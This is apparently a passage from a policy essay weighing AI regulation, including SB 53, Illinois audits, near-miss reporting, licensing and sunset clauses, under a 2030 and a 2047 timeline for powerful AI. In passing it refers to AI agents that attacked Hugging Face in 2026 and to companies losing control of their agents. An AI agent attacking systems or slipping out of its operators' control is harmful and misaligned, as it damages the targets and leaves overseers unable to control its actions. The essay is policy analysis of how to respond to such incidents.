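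The slippery-slope objection is somewhat weaker under this forecast, because it takes more than three years for interest groups to form, definitions to spread and small duties to accumulate. Licensing would more likely follow a sudden shock, as the federal interventions of June 2026 did. To be consistent, an accelerationist who expects superintelligence by 2030 should worry less about what SB 53 might become by the 2040s than about what a frightened government might do next year.

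### If it arrives around 2047

If legislators had twenty years and still worked in two-year rounds, they would get ten chances to revise the law. By 2035 they would have seven years of Illinois audits and eight or nine annual summaries from California. They could find out which tests predict harm, drop duties that produce nothing useful, and add near misses to the definition of an incident if they had not already done so. Starting with transparency looks much better in this case, and an approval system built in 2027 looks worse, because it would spend two decades enforcing rules that people wrote before they understood the technology.

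With more time, legislators also have more chances to adopt licensing. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 2 percent chance of adopting it in each two-year round, and that a transparency law raises this to 3 percent. Over ten rounds, the chance of licensing is about 18 percent without the law and about 26 percent with it, a difference of eight points rather than one. If the law instead satisfies the public and lowers the chance in each round, its benefit to opponents of licensing grows over time in the same way.

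The slippery-slope objection is therefore most persuasive to someone who expects slow AI progress. But that person also has the most time to oppose a licensing law, and by the time one is proposed, they will have a long record of disclosures to argue from. The record will help them if it shows few serious incidents.

Weak laws don't necessarily improve with time, as the history of tobacco warnings shows. Even with a forecast as distant as 2047, the incidents of 2026 are still a reason to act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, and companies that suffer a similar attack next year will need protection.

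### Which conclusions depend on the date

Legislators should broaden the definition of a reportable incident to include near misses, whether powerful AI is close or far off. Near misses may be the only warning they get if it is close, and even if it is far off, they will learn little from a system that records only deaths and enormous losses. Reporting near misses would add little work, since a company that has lost control of its agents has to investigate anyway. Outside verification is also worth having in either case. OpenAI allegedly left incidents out of its public disclosures, which is a reason not to rely on companies' own accounts.

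Any official power to stop a model needs a deadline and quick access to a judge, whether the time available is short or long. If it is short, a wrong order could do its damage before an ordinary court case ended. If it is decades, many successive administrations would inherit the power, and some would be tempted to misuse it.

Other choices depend heavily on the date. Someone who puts most of their probability on 2030 has a good argument for creating an emergency power now, before the evidence is complete, while someone who puts it on 2047 can reasonably ask for several years of audits first. The case for general prior approval depends even more on timing, because such a system takes years to build and does most harm when it is new or out of date.

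The value of a sunset clause, such as the three-year one in the Obernolte and Trahan draft, also depends on when the most dangerous AI systems arrive. The clause is a useful protection against rules that outlive their purpose if those systems are a long way off. But if they arrive around 2030, a law that Congress passed in 2027 with a three-year clause would expire just as they appeared.

Few people are certain enough of either date to plan for only one. Even the researchers whose answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 also gave a 10 percent chance by 2027. Someone who shares their view could support near-miss reporting, audits and a tightly limited emergency power now, and still want years of evidence before developers need permission to release a model.
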